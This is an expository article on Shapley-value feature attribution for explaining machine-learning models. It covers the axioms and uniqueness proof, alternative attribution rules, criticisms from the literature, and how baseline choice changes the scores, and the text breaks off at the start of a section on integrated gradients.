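# Limits of Shapley-Value Feature Attribution for Explaining Trained Models

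## From dividing a payoff to scoring a model's inputs

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among the members of the group that produced it. Machine-learning researchers use it to explain trained models. They treat the model's input features (such as a patient's age or the number of rooms in a house) as the group's members, and the model's output for one particular input as the payoff. Each feature then receives a number, its share of that output. This practice is called feature attribution, and the best-known software for the Shapley version is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

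Shapley values are defined for cooperative games, so someone has to turn a trained model into a game before computing them. Different ways of doing this give different scores for the same prediction, and the disagreements are about this step rather than the arithmetic that follows.

### The cooperative game

In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) use the example of a company whose employees are the players. A coalition is any subset of employees who might come to work on a given day, from nobody to the full staff. The characteristic function v(S) gives the profit for each coalition S. When employee i joins S, the profit changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution to S.

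A player's marginal contribution depends on who is already there. For example, a second driver adds little to a firm with one van. Shapley dealt with this by averaging what each player adds on joining over every order in which the players could join one at a time.

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the procedure with a three-player game. Alone, players 1, 2 and 3 earn 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25.

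| Joining order | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 3, then 1 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| 3, then 2, then 1 | 2 | 9 | 14 |
| 1, then 3, then 2 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| 3, then 1, then 2 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| 1, then 2, then 3 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| 2, then 1, then 3 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| Average | 32/6 ≈ 5.33 | 50/6 ≈ 8.33 | 68/6 ≈ 11.33 |

Player 1 adds 7 when arriving first or second but only 2 when arriving last, because the other two players already earn 23 of the 25. The three players' average contributions add up to 25.

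In symbols, let N be the set of all n players, and for a joining order π let P(i, π) be the set of players who come before i. The Shapley value of player i is then

$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P(i,\pi)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P(i,\pi)\big)\Big]$$

where the sum runs over all n! orders. Many orders put the same coalition in front of player i, and grouping them gives an equivalent formula that runs over coalitions:

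$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big]$$

The fraction is the proportion of arrival orders in which the members of S, and no other players, come before i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! sequences before i, and the remaining players in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences after. For player 1 in the table, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, {2} and {3} have weight 1/6 each, and {2, 3} has weight 1/3. Player 1's share is therefore 7/3 + 7/6 + 7/6 + 2/3, which is 32/6 again.

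Game theorists justify the rule by four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to v(N) − v(∅), the value produced by all the players together minus the value produced with no players. Symmetry gives equal shares to any two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them. The dummy axiom gives zero to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. Additivity requires that if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the two. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms, though the proof and exact scope of this theorem need separate treatment.

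Game theory texts usually state the efficiency axiom with v(∅) fixed at zero, since an empty firm earns nothing. A model with no information about its input still has some typical output, which is seldom zero. Covert and Lee (2022) therefore subtract v(∅) in the axiom in *Shapley values*, their lecture slides on explainable AI. The scores then add up to the difference between the model's output for the full input and that typical output, rather than to the output itself.

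### Three decisions that turn a model into a game

A characteristic function needs a number for every subset of players, but a trained model f gives an output only for a complete input. If a credit model takes age, income and postcode, its output given only age and income is undefined until somebody decides how to handle the missing postcode. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) starts from this problem. It examines 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and finds that three choices define each one: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it condenses the results into scores. Using the Shapley value settles only how to condense the results. Three decisions remain: which output to divide, which features count as players, and what "absent" means. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*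 (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) assigns the choice of players to the modeller.

A classifier typically returns a probability for each class, and the user has to pick which one to explain. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give the example of a Titanic passenger, for whom one can explain either the predicted chance of survival or the predicted chance of death. Other games divide the model's error on one example, or its total error on a data set, instead of its prediction. The choice matters because a feature that pushes a prediction strongly in the wrong direction has a large share of the prediction but may have a negative share of the model's accuracy.

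The players are often the columns of a data table, but several related columns can also form one player. In an image, the players may be single pixels or patches of neighbouring pixels, and on a chessboard each piece can be a player. Kumar and colleagues show that the choice of players may change the scores even when the model's predictions stay the same.

Absence is the hardest of the three. A present feature keeps its value from the explained input, the single input whose prediction is under study, but an absent feature needs a substitute value. One option is to take substitutes from a baseline, a fixed reference input, so that v(S) is the output of f with the features in S taken from the explained input and the rest from the baseline. Another is to average the output over many substitutes. Marginal filling draws them from the data without regard to the present features, while conditional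 filling draws only values that fit with the present features. For example, if the present feature is an age of six, marginal filling may pair it with a mortgage, but conditional filling will not. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that the method of removal can significantly change both the scores and their interpretation.

### A model with two features

Consider the function f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2, with explained input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The output to divide is the value of f, the players are the two features, and an absent feature takes the value 0. Four evaluations of f define the game, one for each subset of the features.

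| Coalition S | Input to f | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| {1} | (1, 0) | 2 |
| {2} | (0, 1) | 0 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1) | 3 |

The two inputs can join in either order. If x1 joins first, it adds 2 and x2 then adds 1. If x2 joins first, it adds 0 and x1 then adds 3. The average is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 for x1 and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for x2. These averages sum to 3, the difference between f(1, 1) and f(0, 0).

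The same answer also follows from the axioms. The function is the sum of 2·x1 and x1·x2. In the game built from 2·x1, feature x2 is a dummy, so x1 gets all 2. In the game built from x1·x2, neither feature adds anything without the other, so by symmetry they split the 1 evenly. By additivity, each feature's shares from the two games are summed, which gives x1 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and x2 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

Simpler ways of scoring the features miscount the product term. Resetting x1 alone lowers the output from 3 to 0, and resetting x2 alone lowers it from 3 to 2. Using these drops as scores gives 3 and 1, which add up to 4 instead of 3 because each includes the whole product term. Switching on each feature alone from the baseline gives scores of 2 and 0, which leave out the product term.

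The score of 0.5 is the effect of moving x2 from 0 to 1, averaged over two settings of x1. The move changes f by 1 when x1 is 1 and does not change f when x1 is 0. Only one of these settings matches the explained input, and another baseline would give an average over different settings.

### From Shapley's paper to SHAP

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects in a game, and economists and political scientists were its first users. Statisticians adopted it well before the current interest in explaining neural networks. Kumar and colleagues trace this use to work on linear regression by Kruskal in 1987 and by Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001, in which the payoff was R², the fraction of the variation in the data that the regression accounts for. The resulting scores describe the predictors' contributions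 across a whole data set, not in any single case.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko, at the University of Ljubljana, applied the Shapley value to single predictions. They objected that existing general-purpose methods varied only one feature at a time. In the logical expression "1 OR 1", the result is still certain to be 1 when either value is hidden, so a method that hides one value at a time must conclude that neither matters. Their game avoids this by considering all coalitions of features. With both values hidden, three of the four possible inputs give 1, so the expected output is 3/4. Revealing either value raises it to 1. The two values share this increase of 1/4 equally, so each gets 1/8.

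Štrumbelj and Kononenko changed how they handled absent features. In 2009 they retrained the classifier on every subset of features, which is slow and, more seriously, explains a collection of models instead of the one in use. Their 2010 method kept the trained classifier and averaged its output over all possible values of the absent features, treating each value as equally likely. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014) presented a single method for classification and regression models, which they had earlier treated separately. They tested it on 122 participants, and the results suggested that the explanations helped people understand the model.

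Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). A forerunner, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), explicitly extends the Ljubljana method. The 2017 paper's main contribution was to unify existing methods. Lundberg and Lee observed that six of them all explain a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature. One was LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single prediction. They argued that within this class only the Shapley value has a certain set of desirable properties, and they supplied faster estimators and a software package.

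They defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S, which is conditional filling. The distributions this requires are hard to estimate, so they suggested assuming that the features are independent when computing v(S), which turns conditional filling into marginal filling. On real data, this assumption is usually false. The general-purpose estimator in the paper that made the method popular therefore approximates a different game from the one the paper defines, and much of the later controversy stems from this mismatch.

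### Counting coalitions and sampling orders

With n features there are 2^n coalitions, because each feature is either in or out. Ten features need 1,024 values of v, twenty need about a million, and thirty need about a billion. Under marginal or conditional filling, each value is an average over many runs of the model. Covert and Lee put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of players.

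The joining-order formula suggests the remedy, which is to draw random orders, add the features one by one in each, and average what each feature adds. In the two-feature example, suppose x1 comes first in 54 of 100 random orders. The estimate for x1 is then (54·2 + 46·3)/100 = 2.46, and the estimate for x2 is 0.54. Both are off by 0.04, but they still sum to exactly 3 because the steps along any order add up to the full difference. Chen and colleagues list this as an advantage of going through each order in full, along with halving the number of evaluations.

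For each sample, Štrumbelj and Kononenko drew a random feature order and a random filler input to supply values for absent features. They then built two inputs that differed only in the feature of interest. In both, features earlier in the order kept their values from the explained input, and later ones took the filler's. The sample was the difference between the model's outputs on these two inputs. For outputs between 0 and 1, they calculated that about 65,000 samples per feature suffice in the worst case to bring 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value, regardless of the number of features. In their experiments, about a thousand samples per feature already gave a reasonably low error. Explaining a prediction still takes longer when there are more features, and for one model on a heart-arrhythmia data set with 279 features, it took more than an hour on a laptop of the time.

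Faster methods include Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's estimators, which samples coalitions and estimates the scores with a weighted linear regression. For models made of decision trees, another algorithm computes the scores exactly under a baseline or marginal filling, in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of baselines. More computing power reduces the error in computing a given game's Shapley values, but it doesn't help determine whether that game was the right one.

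### Policies and state-value estimates

When a trained model plays games or controls a robot, its "output" can mean more than one thing. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. At each moment the environment is in some state, which in Tic-Tac-Toe is the board and whose turn it is. The agent's policy is the function that chooses an action, or gives a probability for each action, in a given state. Its state-value estimate is a prediction of how well it will do from that state. For the same position, a chess program might give a knight move a probability of 60% under its policy and estimate its chance of winning at 70%.

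The payoff can be either the probability of an action or the estimate of future reward. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) builds games from both, and *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) also separates them. A feature can have a large share of one and almost none of the other. In chess, for example, a distant queen can account for most of the expected reward but have no bearing on which pawn the agent pushes. Agents often use neural networks to compute both the probability and the estimate. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that in large problems one has to approximate the characteristic function as well as the Shapley sum.

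The term "value function" can refer to two different things. Reinforcement-learning papers use it for the state-value estimate, which takes a state of the game and returns a forecast. Several papers on Shapley scores use it for the characteristic function v(S), which takes a coalition of features and returns whatever output its designer chose to divide.

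## What the uniqueness theorem proves and which axioms it needs

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) note in *Feature Importance* that most papers using Shapley values cite the four axioms. The axioms matter because Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies all four. The proof is short and shows what each axiom contributes.

### The proof

Some games, such as unanimity games, are so simple that three of the axioms determine the division. In the unanimity game on a set T of players, a coalition earns 1 if it includes every member of T, and 0 otherwise. For example, the model x1·x2 gives the unanimity game on {1, 2} when the explained input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

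Suppose the payoff is c instead of 1. Players outside T never change what a coalition earns, so they get 0 by the dummy axiom. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares by symmetry. These shares add up to c by efficiency, so each is c/|T|.

Any game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of unanimity games. (If a model's v(∅) isn't zero, one first subtracts it from the value of every coalition, which leaves all marginal contributions as they were.) Endriss (2025), in *Fairness in Coalitional Games*, computes the weights from the smallest sets upwards:

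$$c_T=v(T)-\sum_{\emptyset\neq R\subsetneq T}c_R$$

A single player's weight is what that player earns alone. A pair's weight is what the two earn together beyond their separate earnings, and a larger set's weight is whatever the weights of its subsets leave unexplained. Adding the weights of all the sets inside a coalition gives back that coalition's value. Additivity then says that a player's share of the whole game is the sum of that player's shares of the pieces:

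$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{c_T}{|T|}$$

Any rule that satisfies the axioms must give these shares, so at most one such rule exists. Averaging each player's marginal contributions over all joining orders satisfies the axioms. In every order, the contributions sum to v(N) − v(∅) and a dummy adds nothing. Swapping two equivalent players in an order swaps their contributions, so their averages are equal. When two games are added, so are their marginal contributions. The two formulas must therefore agree.

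For f = 2·x1 + x1·x2, the weights are 2 on {1}, 0 on {2} and 3 − 2 − 0 = 1 on {1, 2}. The share of x1 is 2 + 1/2 = 2.5 and the share of x2 is 1/2, as before. The earlier three-player game, in which the full group earns 25, is a better test because some of its weights are negative.

| Set T | v(T) | Weight | Share per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| {2} | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| {3} | 14 | 14 | 14 |
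| {1, 2} | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 23 | −2 | −1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 25 | −5 | −5/3 |

Player 1 gets 7 − 5/3 ≈ 5.33, player 2 gets 11 − 1 − 5/3 ≈ 8.33 and player 3 gets 14 − 1 − 5/3 ≈ 11.33. These match the averages over the six joining orders.

The theorem applies the axioms to every possible game, while a user has one model and one prediction to explain. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that a much smaller collection is enough: the game in question, its subgames, and any games formed by adding and subtracting these. A subgame includes only some of the players, which for a model means the same prediction with some features absent throughout.

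### Dropping one axiom at a time

Dropping any one of the axioms allows other rules. For example, the model f = 2·x1 + x1·x2·x3 has a fourth feature that it ignores. Every feature equals 1 in the explained input and 0 in the baseline, so the output to divide is 3. Each alternative rule in the table breaks one axiom and satisfies the other three.

| Rule | Axiom it breaks | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Total |
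|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | none | 7/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 3 |
| Banzhaf value | efficiency | 9/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 11/4 |
| Leave-one-out | efficiency | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| One fixed joining order (1, 2, 3, 4) | symmetry | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Equal split among all features | dummy | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3 |
| Equal split among features that aren't dummies | additivity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

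The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting power. It is also an average of marginal contributions, but every coalition gets the same weight:

$$\beta_i(v)=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big]$$

In a three-player unanimity game, a player makes a difference only when the other two are already present. That is one of the four coalitions the player could join, so each player's Banzhaf value is 1/4, compared with a Shapley value of 1/3. The gap grows quickly with the size of the interaction. In a ten-player unanimity game, each player gets 1/10 under the Shapley value and 1/512 under the Banzhaf value, so the ten Banzhaf values add up to only about 2% of the payoff. The total can also exceed the payoff. In the earlier three-player game with a payoff of 25, the Banzhaf values are 5.75, 8.75 and 11.75, which add up to 26.25.

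Leave-one-out resets one feature at a time, as in the two-feature example, and gives feature i the value v(N) − v(N∖{i}). Here it counts the product term three times.

A fixed joining order gives the whole product term to x3 because x3 arrives last of the three. Some less arbitrary rules also give up symmetry, such as the Owen value, which uses groups of players fixed in advance. The equal split among all features would make a poor explanation because it credits a feature that the model ignores. The last rule in the table comes from Kumar and colleagues, who use it to examine what additivity is for.

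### Which rule suits which purpose

Game theorists call rules of this kind power indices. In *Dimensions of Power*, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) compare several of them as tools for explaining models and don't name a single best one. They suggest leave-one-out for a direct decision about one feature, such as whether to remove it. It is the only index they examine whose sign always agrees with the effect of removing the feature from the full set. They suggest the Shapley or Banzhaf value for a broader picture of how features contribute across many subsets.

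A player's Shapley value can be 0 even when leave-one-out, which removes that player from the full group, changes the payoff. Naudot and colleagues construct a game in which {1} and {2, 3} each earn 1 and every other coalition earns 0. Player 1 adds 1 when arriving first, subtracts 1 when arriving last and changes nothing in between, for an average of 0. The other two players also average 0. Yet removing player 1 from the full group raises the payoff from 0 to 1. If adding a player never lowers the payoff, the Shapley values can't all be 0 unless every coalition earns 0. If adding a player always raises the payoff, the Shapley value and leave-one-out also agree on the direction of each player's effect. Trained models seldom meet either condition, because features often push a prediction in both directions.

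A user may want to know how many pieces of evidence a model typically needs before its output changes, whichever features supply it. For this, Naudot and colleagues recommend the Υ value, which scores each position in the order of arrival rather than each player. The score is the average change in payoff as coalitions grow from one size to the next. In the three-player game worth 25, the first player to arrive adds 10.67 on average, the second 10 and the third 4.33, which still sum to 25.

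Naudot and colleagues advise checking whether the top-ranked feature changes under another index. They see a change as a reason to find out what each index measures, but not necessarily to distrust either one.

### Efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom as demands on explanations

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) treats efficiency as part of the problem's definition, because the user wants to apportion the entire difference between two outputs. Efficiency gives the Shapley value an advantage over leave-one-out, whose scores can total 5 when the output is 3, so that a score of 3 has no obvious relation to the output.

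Efficiency also fixes the baseline against which the output is explained. Kumar and colleagues draw on social science research finding that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that didn't happen. Shapley scores can explain why the model gave this output rather than v(∅). Under marginal or conditional filling, v(∅) is an average output, and there may be no case in the data with that output. For instance, if a model's predictions cluster near 0 and 1, the average might be 0.4, which nobody who knows the model would expect as a prediction.

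They also doubt that people want the credit split at all. In an example they take from this literature, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. A beetle with both mutations would still have long wings if it lost either one, but not if it lived at another temperature, so people prefer the temperature as the explanation. If long wings count as a payoff of 1, the Shapley value gives 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation. This also ranks the temperature first, so the disagreement is over whether the mutations should get any credit. I expect the answer to depend on the use, since a geneticist would want to know about the mutations but someone deciding how warm to keep the beetles would not.

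Symmetry is harder to justify when one feature causes another. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019) argue that the four axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models. They drop symmetry and average only over some joining orders, such as those that place causes before their effects. If one feature fully determines another, the cause then gets all the credit for the information they share. Kumar and colleagues object that this makes the scores sensitive to how much the user knows about the causes.

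The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes v. It has the fewest critics, since a feature that the model never uses should score zero. But under conditional filling, such a feature can still change v, so the axiom doesn't guarantee that it scores zero.

### The dispute over additivity

Kumar and colleagues object mainly to additivity. They argue that the sum of two games has no especially clear meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". But such sums are common in machine learning. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, so by additivity a feature's score for the forest is the average of its scores for the trees. In another example, from Rozemberczki and colleagues, the payoff is a classifier's fit to data, measured by cross-entropy, and a feature's score on two pooled data sets is the sum of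 its scores on each.

Sundararajan and Najmi defend additivity more generally, arguing that any list of scores forces the model into a linear form, so the scores should at least preserve whatever linear structure the model already has. For a linear model with independent features, Kumar and colleagues derive the score βi·(xi − E[Xi]), the coefficient times the feature's difference from its mean. If each room adds 3 to a predicted price and the average house has four rooms, a six-room house gets a score of 6 for its rooms. An equal split among features that aren't dummies would instead give every feature with a nonzero effect the same score, and Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity seems necessary for meaningful scores here. The benefit depends on which model output the user divides among the features, since logistic regression, for example, is linear in the log-odds but not in the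 probability.

They object that this benefit does not extend to models with interactions. Suppose a model multiplies its features, which are independent and have mean 0. Every coalition except the full set has an expected output of 0, so all features get equal shares whatever their values. With three features at 0.1, 10 and 5, the output is 5 and each feature scores 1.67. Adding 1 to the first feature would raise the output by 50, but adding 1 to the second would raise it by only 0.5, so a user can't learn from the scores which change would move the prediction most.

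The game in this example is a single unanimity game with a payoff of 5. Symmetry and efficiency alone force the equal split, so the example does not count against additivity. The differences between the features' values are lost when the game is defined, before any axiom is applied, because replacing any one factor by its mean reduces the product to 0.

The Shapley value can also be derived without assuming additivity. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, replaced additivity and the dummy axiom with strong monotonicity. This condition requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's share is at least as large too. A share can therefore depend only on the player's own marginal contributions. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies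 strong monotonicity.

The equal split among non-dummy features fails this test. For x1·x2·x3, it gives x2 a score of 1/3. Adding the term 2·x1 changes none of x2's marginal contributions but raises its score to 1, and adding 20·x1 instead raises it to 7. Under any efficient, symmetric method that violates additivity, some feature's score can change even when its marginal contributions don't.

Lundberg and Lee relied on Young's result in their 2017 paper but claimed that symmetry was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi show that it is needed. Assigning credit by a fixed joining order satisfies the conditions that Lundberg and Lee kept, but for a product of three features it can give nearly all the credit to whichever feature comes last.

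The uniqueness theorem does not make a single number per feature a good summary of an interaction. Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason to expect importance to be additive when features interact, and they ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. A feature's Shapley value is exactly its own weight plus an equal share of the weight of every interaction it belongs to, but the reader sees only the sum. For example, at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the models 2·x1 + x1·x2 and 2.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 both give x1 a score of 2.5 and x2 a score of 0.5, but resetting x1 to 0 takes the output to 0 in the first model and to 0.5 in the second.

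### Feature selection

Feature selection means choosing a small set of features that predicts well. In *Shapley values for feature selection*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) use toy counterexamples to argue that the axioms may work against this goal.

A game with three features can produce the conflict. Suppose the payoff measures how well a model fits the data. Feature A contributes 10 alone. Feature B, a noisy copy of A, contributes 6 alone and nothing once A is present. Feature C adds 2 to any coalition's payoff. The Shapley values are (10 + 4)/2 = 7 for A, (6 + 0)/2 = 3 for B and 2 for C. Someone who keeps the two features with the highest values will choose A and B, which give a fit of 10, although A and C would give 12.

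B is not a dummy, because it helps whenever A is missing. The proof represents the overlap between A and B as a weight of −6 on the pair, which symmetry and efficiency split equally between them. For feature selection, all of that weight should go to B. Verdinelli and Wasserman question why axioms for feature importance should refer to every submodel. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats the criticism because Shapley values may give nonzero importance to irrelevant features.

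Methods designed for feature selection return a set of features instead of a list of scores. Covert and colleagues find that several of them satisfy close counterparts of symmetry and the dummy axiom, but apparently no counterpart of efficiency or additivity. The properties they satisfy are too weak to single out one method, so a user who switches to them loses the uniqueness guarantee.

### One answer for each characteristic function

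The theorem applies only once someone has chosen v. Suppose we want to explain the output of the model x1·x2 at the input (2, 5). With baseline (0, 0), only the full coalition has a nonzero output, so the two features get 5 each. With baseline (1, 1), the outputs are 1 for the empty coalition, 2 for {1}, 5 for {2} and 10 for both, so x1 gets 3 and x2 gets 6. Each pair of scores is the only one that satisfies the four axioms for its own v.

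For a given game, the uniqueness theorem rules out every division except the Shapley value, so Sundararajan and Najmi go too far when they conclude that having so many possible games renders the result "meaningless". But the theorem can't settle a disagreement between two people who have defined different games. Naudot and colleagues likewise hold that an index gives a suitable explanation only if the game matches the question.

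Sundararajan and Najmi try to close part of the gap by stating the axioms for the model f instead of for v. With continuous features, infinitely many methods then satisfy the original four axioms. One is what they call Baseline Shapley, the version that fills in absent features from a baseline. Another is integrated gradients, which accumulates each feature's effect along a straight line from the baseline to the explained input. For f = (x1 + x2)³, with input (5, 1) and baseline (0, 0), Baseline Shapley attributes 170 to x1 and 46 to x2, while integrated gradients attributes 180 and 36.

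Choosing between Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients requires further axioms. Both methods satisfy affine scale invariance, so switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves its score unchanged. Adding demand monotonicity, under which raising a feature must not lower its score if the model's output never falls as that feature rises, leaves Baseline Shapley as the only option. Integrated gradients is the only option if one instead requires scores proportional to the features' values whenever the model depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. For example, inputs of 5 and 1 could receive scores of 180 and 36. Both results also assume some technical conditions, and none of these axioms determines the baseline that both methods need.

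## How the choice of baseline changes the scores

Baseline Shapley is the simplest way to turn a model into a game. Sundararajan and Najmi gave it this name, though earlier papers had used variants of it. For an explained input x and a baseline x′, the characteristic function is

$$v(S)=f\big(x_S,\;x'_{N\setminus S}\big)$$

so the features in S take their values from x and the rest take theirs from x′. The Shapley values of this game divide the difference f(x) − f(x′). Each coalition needs only one run of the model, and the user doesn't have to estimate any probability distribution. The user does have to supply the baseline, and a different baseline can reverse the ranking of the features.

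### One model, four baselines

Suppose the earlier model f = 2·x1 + x1·x2 is a lender's score, where x1 is 1 if the applicant has a steady income and x2 is 1 if the applicant has a good repayment record. A steady income adds 2 points, and a good record adds 1 more, but only for someone with a steady income. The applicant at the input (1, 1) has both and scores 3.

With baseline (0, 1), feature x2 equals 1 whether it is present or absent. The output is 3 for every coalition that contains x1 and 0 for the others, so x1 gets all 3 points. With baseline (1, 0), the output is 2 for coalitions without x2 and 3 for those with it, so x2 gets 1 point and x1 gets nothing.

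| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Compared with what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | An applicant with neither |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 | An applicant with a good record but no income |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | An applicant with an income but no good record |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | An identical applicant |
| Average of all four | 1.25 | 1.375 | 0.375 | The four applicants above, equally weighted |

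Every row uses the same model and applicant, and each is correct for its own comparison. Income is the more important feature in the first two rows and has no importance in the third.

For the averaged version, Sundararajan and Najmi draw the baseline from a distribution D and use the expected output as the characteristic function:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\Big[f\big(x_S,\;x'_{N\setminus S}\big)\Big]$$

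By additivity, averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the games and then computing the scores once. If D is the data set, this is marginal filling. The scores then add up to the output minus the average output, so here they total 3 − 1.25 = 1.75.

Averaging over baselines can give different scores from using the average input as the baseline. The two agree in this example, since the single baseline (0.5, 0.5) also gives 1.375 and 0.375. But if the lender's records contained only applicants with both advantages and applicants with neither, in equal numbers, the average input would still be (0.5, 0.5), while averaging over the actual applicants would give 1.25 and 0.25.

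### Features that match the baseline

A feature with the same value in the explained input and the baseline always scores zero. Adding it to a coalition replaces its value with an identical one, so the model's input doesn't change and neither does v. This makes the feature a dummy in this game, however strongly the model depends on it. With a black baseline, every black pixel in a photograph scores zero, including the black parts of a road sign, even if the model uses them to recognise the sign. A white baseline has the same problem with white pixels.

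Sundararajan and Najmi use the choice of baseline to leave out features that a person can't change. A rejected loan applicant may want to know only about things they can change, such as getting a high school diploma. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age scores zero and the explanation covers only the other features. The same baseline would be a bad choice for an auditor looking for age discrimination, because age would score zero even if it was the main reason for the refusal.

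When scores are averaged over many baselines, a feature scores zero for this reason only if every baseline matches the input on that feature. Each baseline that matches still brings the feature's average score closer to zero. In the table, x1 scores an average of 2.75 over the two baselines where it differs from the applicant's value, and 1.375 over all four.

### Zero, mean and median inputs

A model processes a baseline like any other input, even one meant to represent the absence of information. Many users look for such a neutral baseline, and the usual candidates are an input of all zeros and the mean or median of the data.

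What a baseline of zero represents depends on the units. Suppose a model's output rises by 1 for each degree Celsius, and the explained input is 20 °C. A baseline of 0 °C gives temperature a score of 20. If the user converts the data to Fahrenheit and again chooses zero, the baseline is now about −17.8 °C and the score is 37.8. Affine scale invariance doesn't prevent this, since it applies only if the user converts the baseline along with the data.

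Zero can also be a strong signal. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) compares two physical systems. In a model of heat spreading through a material, a value of zero means no heat. In a model of fluid flowing through porous ground, each input value is the permeability of one cell, so setting a cell to zero blocks flow through it.

A mean baseline can also contain values that no real case has, such as 0.3 for a yes-or-no feature. The mean also leans towards whatever is most common in the data. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) reports this problem for tissue slides, where the dataset mean often favours the dominant class. A baseline of zeros may also have an unintended meaning there, because the model's inputs are numerical summaries of image patches and not raw pixels. The paper's method instead uses patches from slides without tumours as the baseline for explaining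 tumour slides.

The median of a feature is usually a value that occurs in the data. But if most applicants have no investment income, the median is zero, and an applicant with none gets a score of zero for that feature, even if the model penalizes them heavily for having none. Taken together, the medians of all the features can also describe an applicant unlike anyone in the data.

Requiring the model's output for the baseline to be neutral doesn't settle the choice either, because baselines with the same output can give different scores. The model outputs 0 for both (0, 0) and (0, 1), but x2 gets a score of 0.5 with the first baseline and 0 with the second. Even in chess, where a board with only the two kings looks like an obvious empty baseline, the user is still comparing one position with another.

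### What the Baseline Shapley theorem settles

Sundararajan and Najmi state their axioms for the model f instead of v, which changes what some of them mean. The dummy axiom now concerns features that f never uses. Symmetry applies when f treats two features alike and they have equal values in the explained input and equal values in the baseline. Linearity extends additivity to weighted sums of models.

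Once efficiency, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity are added, Baseline Shapley is the only method left, under some technical conditions. The proof turns the explanation problem into one that economists had already solved, which is how to share the cost of a joint service among customers with different demands:

1. Shift every feature so that its baseline value is zero, and reverse the sign of any feature whose explained value is then negative. By affine scale invariance, the scores stay the same.
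2. Write the model as the difference between two functions that never fall as a feature rises. For example, x1·x2 − 3·x2 can fall as x2 rises, but for non-negative inputs x1·x2 and 3·x2 never do. By linearity, the model's scores are the differences between the scores for the two functions.
3. Treat each function as a cost and each feature value as a customer's demand. Friedman and Moulin had shown in 1999 that only one cost-sharing rule satisfies the corresponding axioms, and with a baseline of zero Baseline Shapley is that rule.

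The second step assumes that the model's derivatives are bounded, which excludes decision trees because their output jumps. Baseline Shapley still works on trees, but this proof doesn't show that it is the only option for them.

The theorem holds for all four baselines in the lender example because the proof starts from a given baseline.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients depends on a baseline in the same way, as its formula shows:

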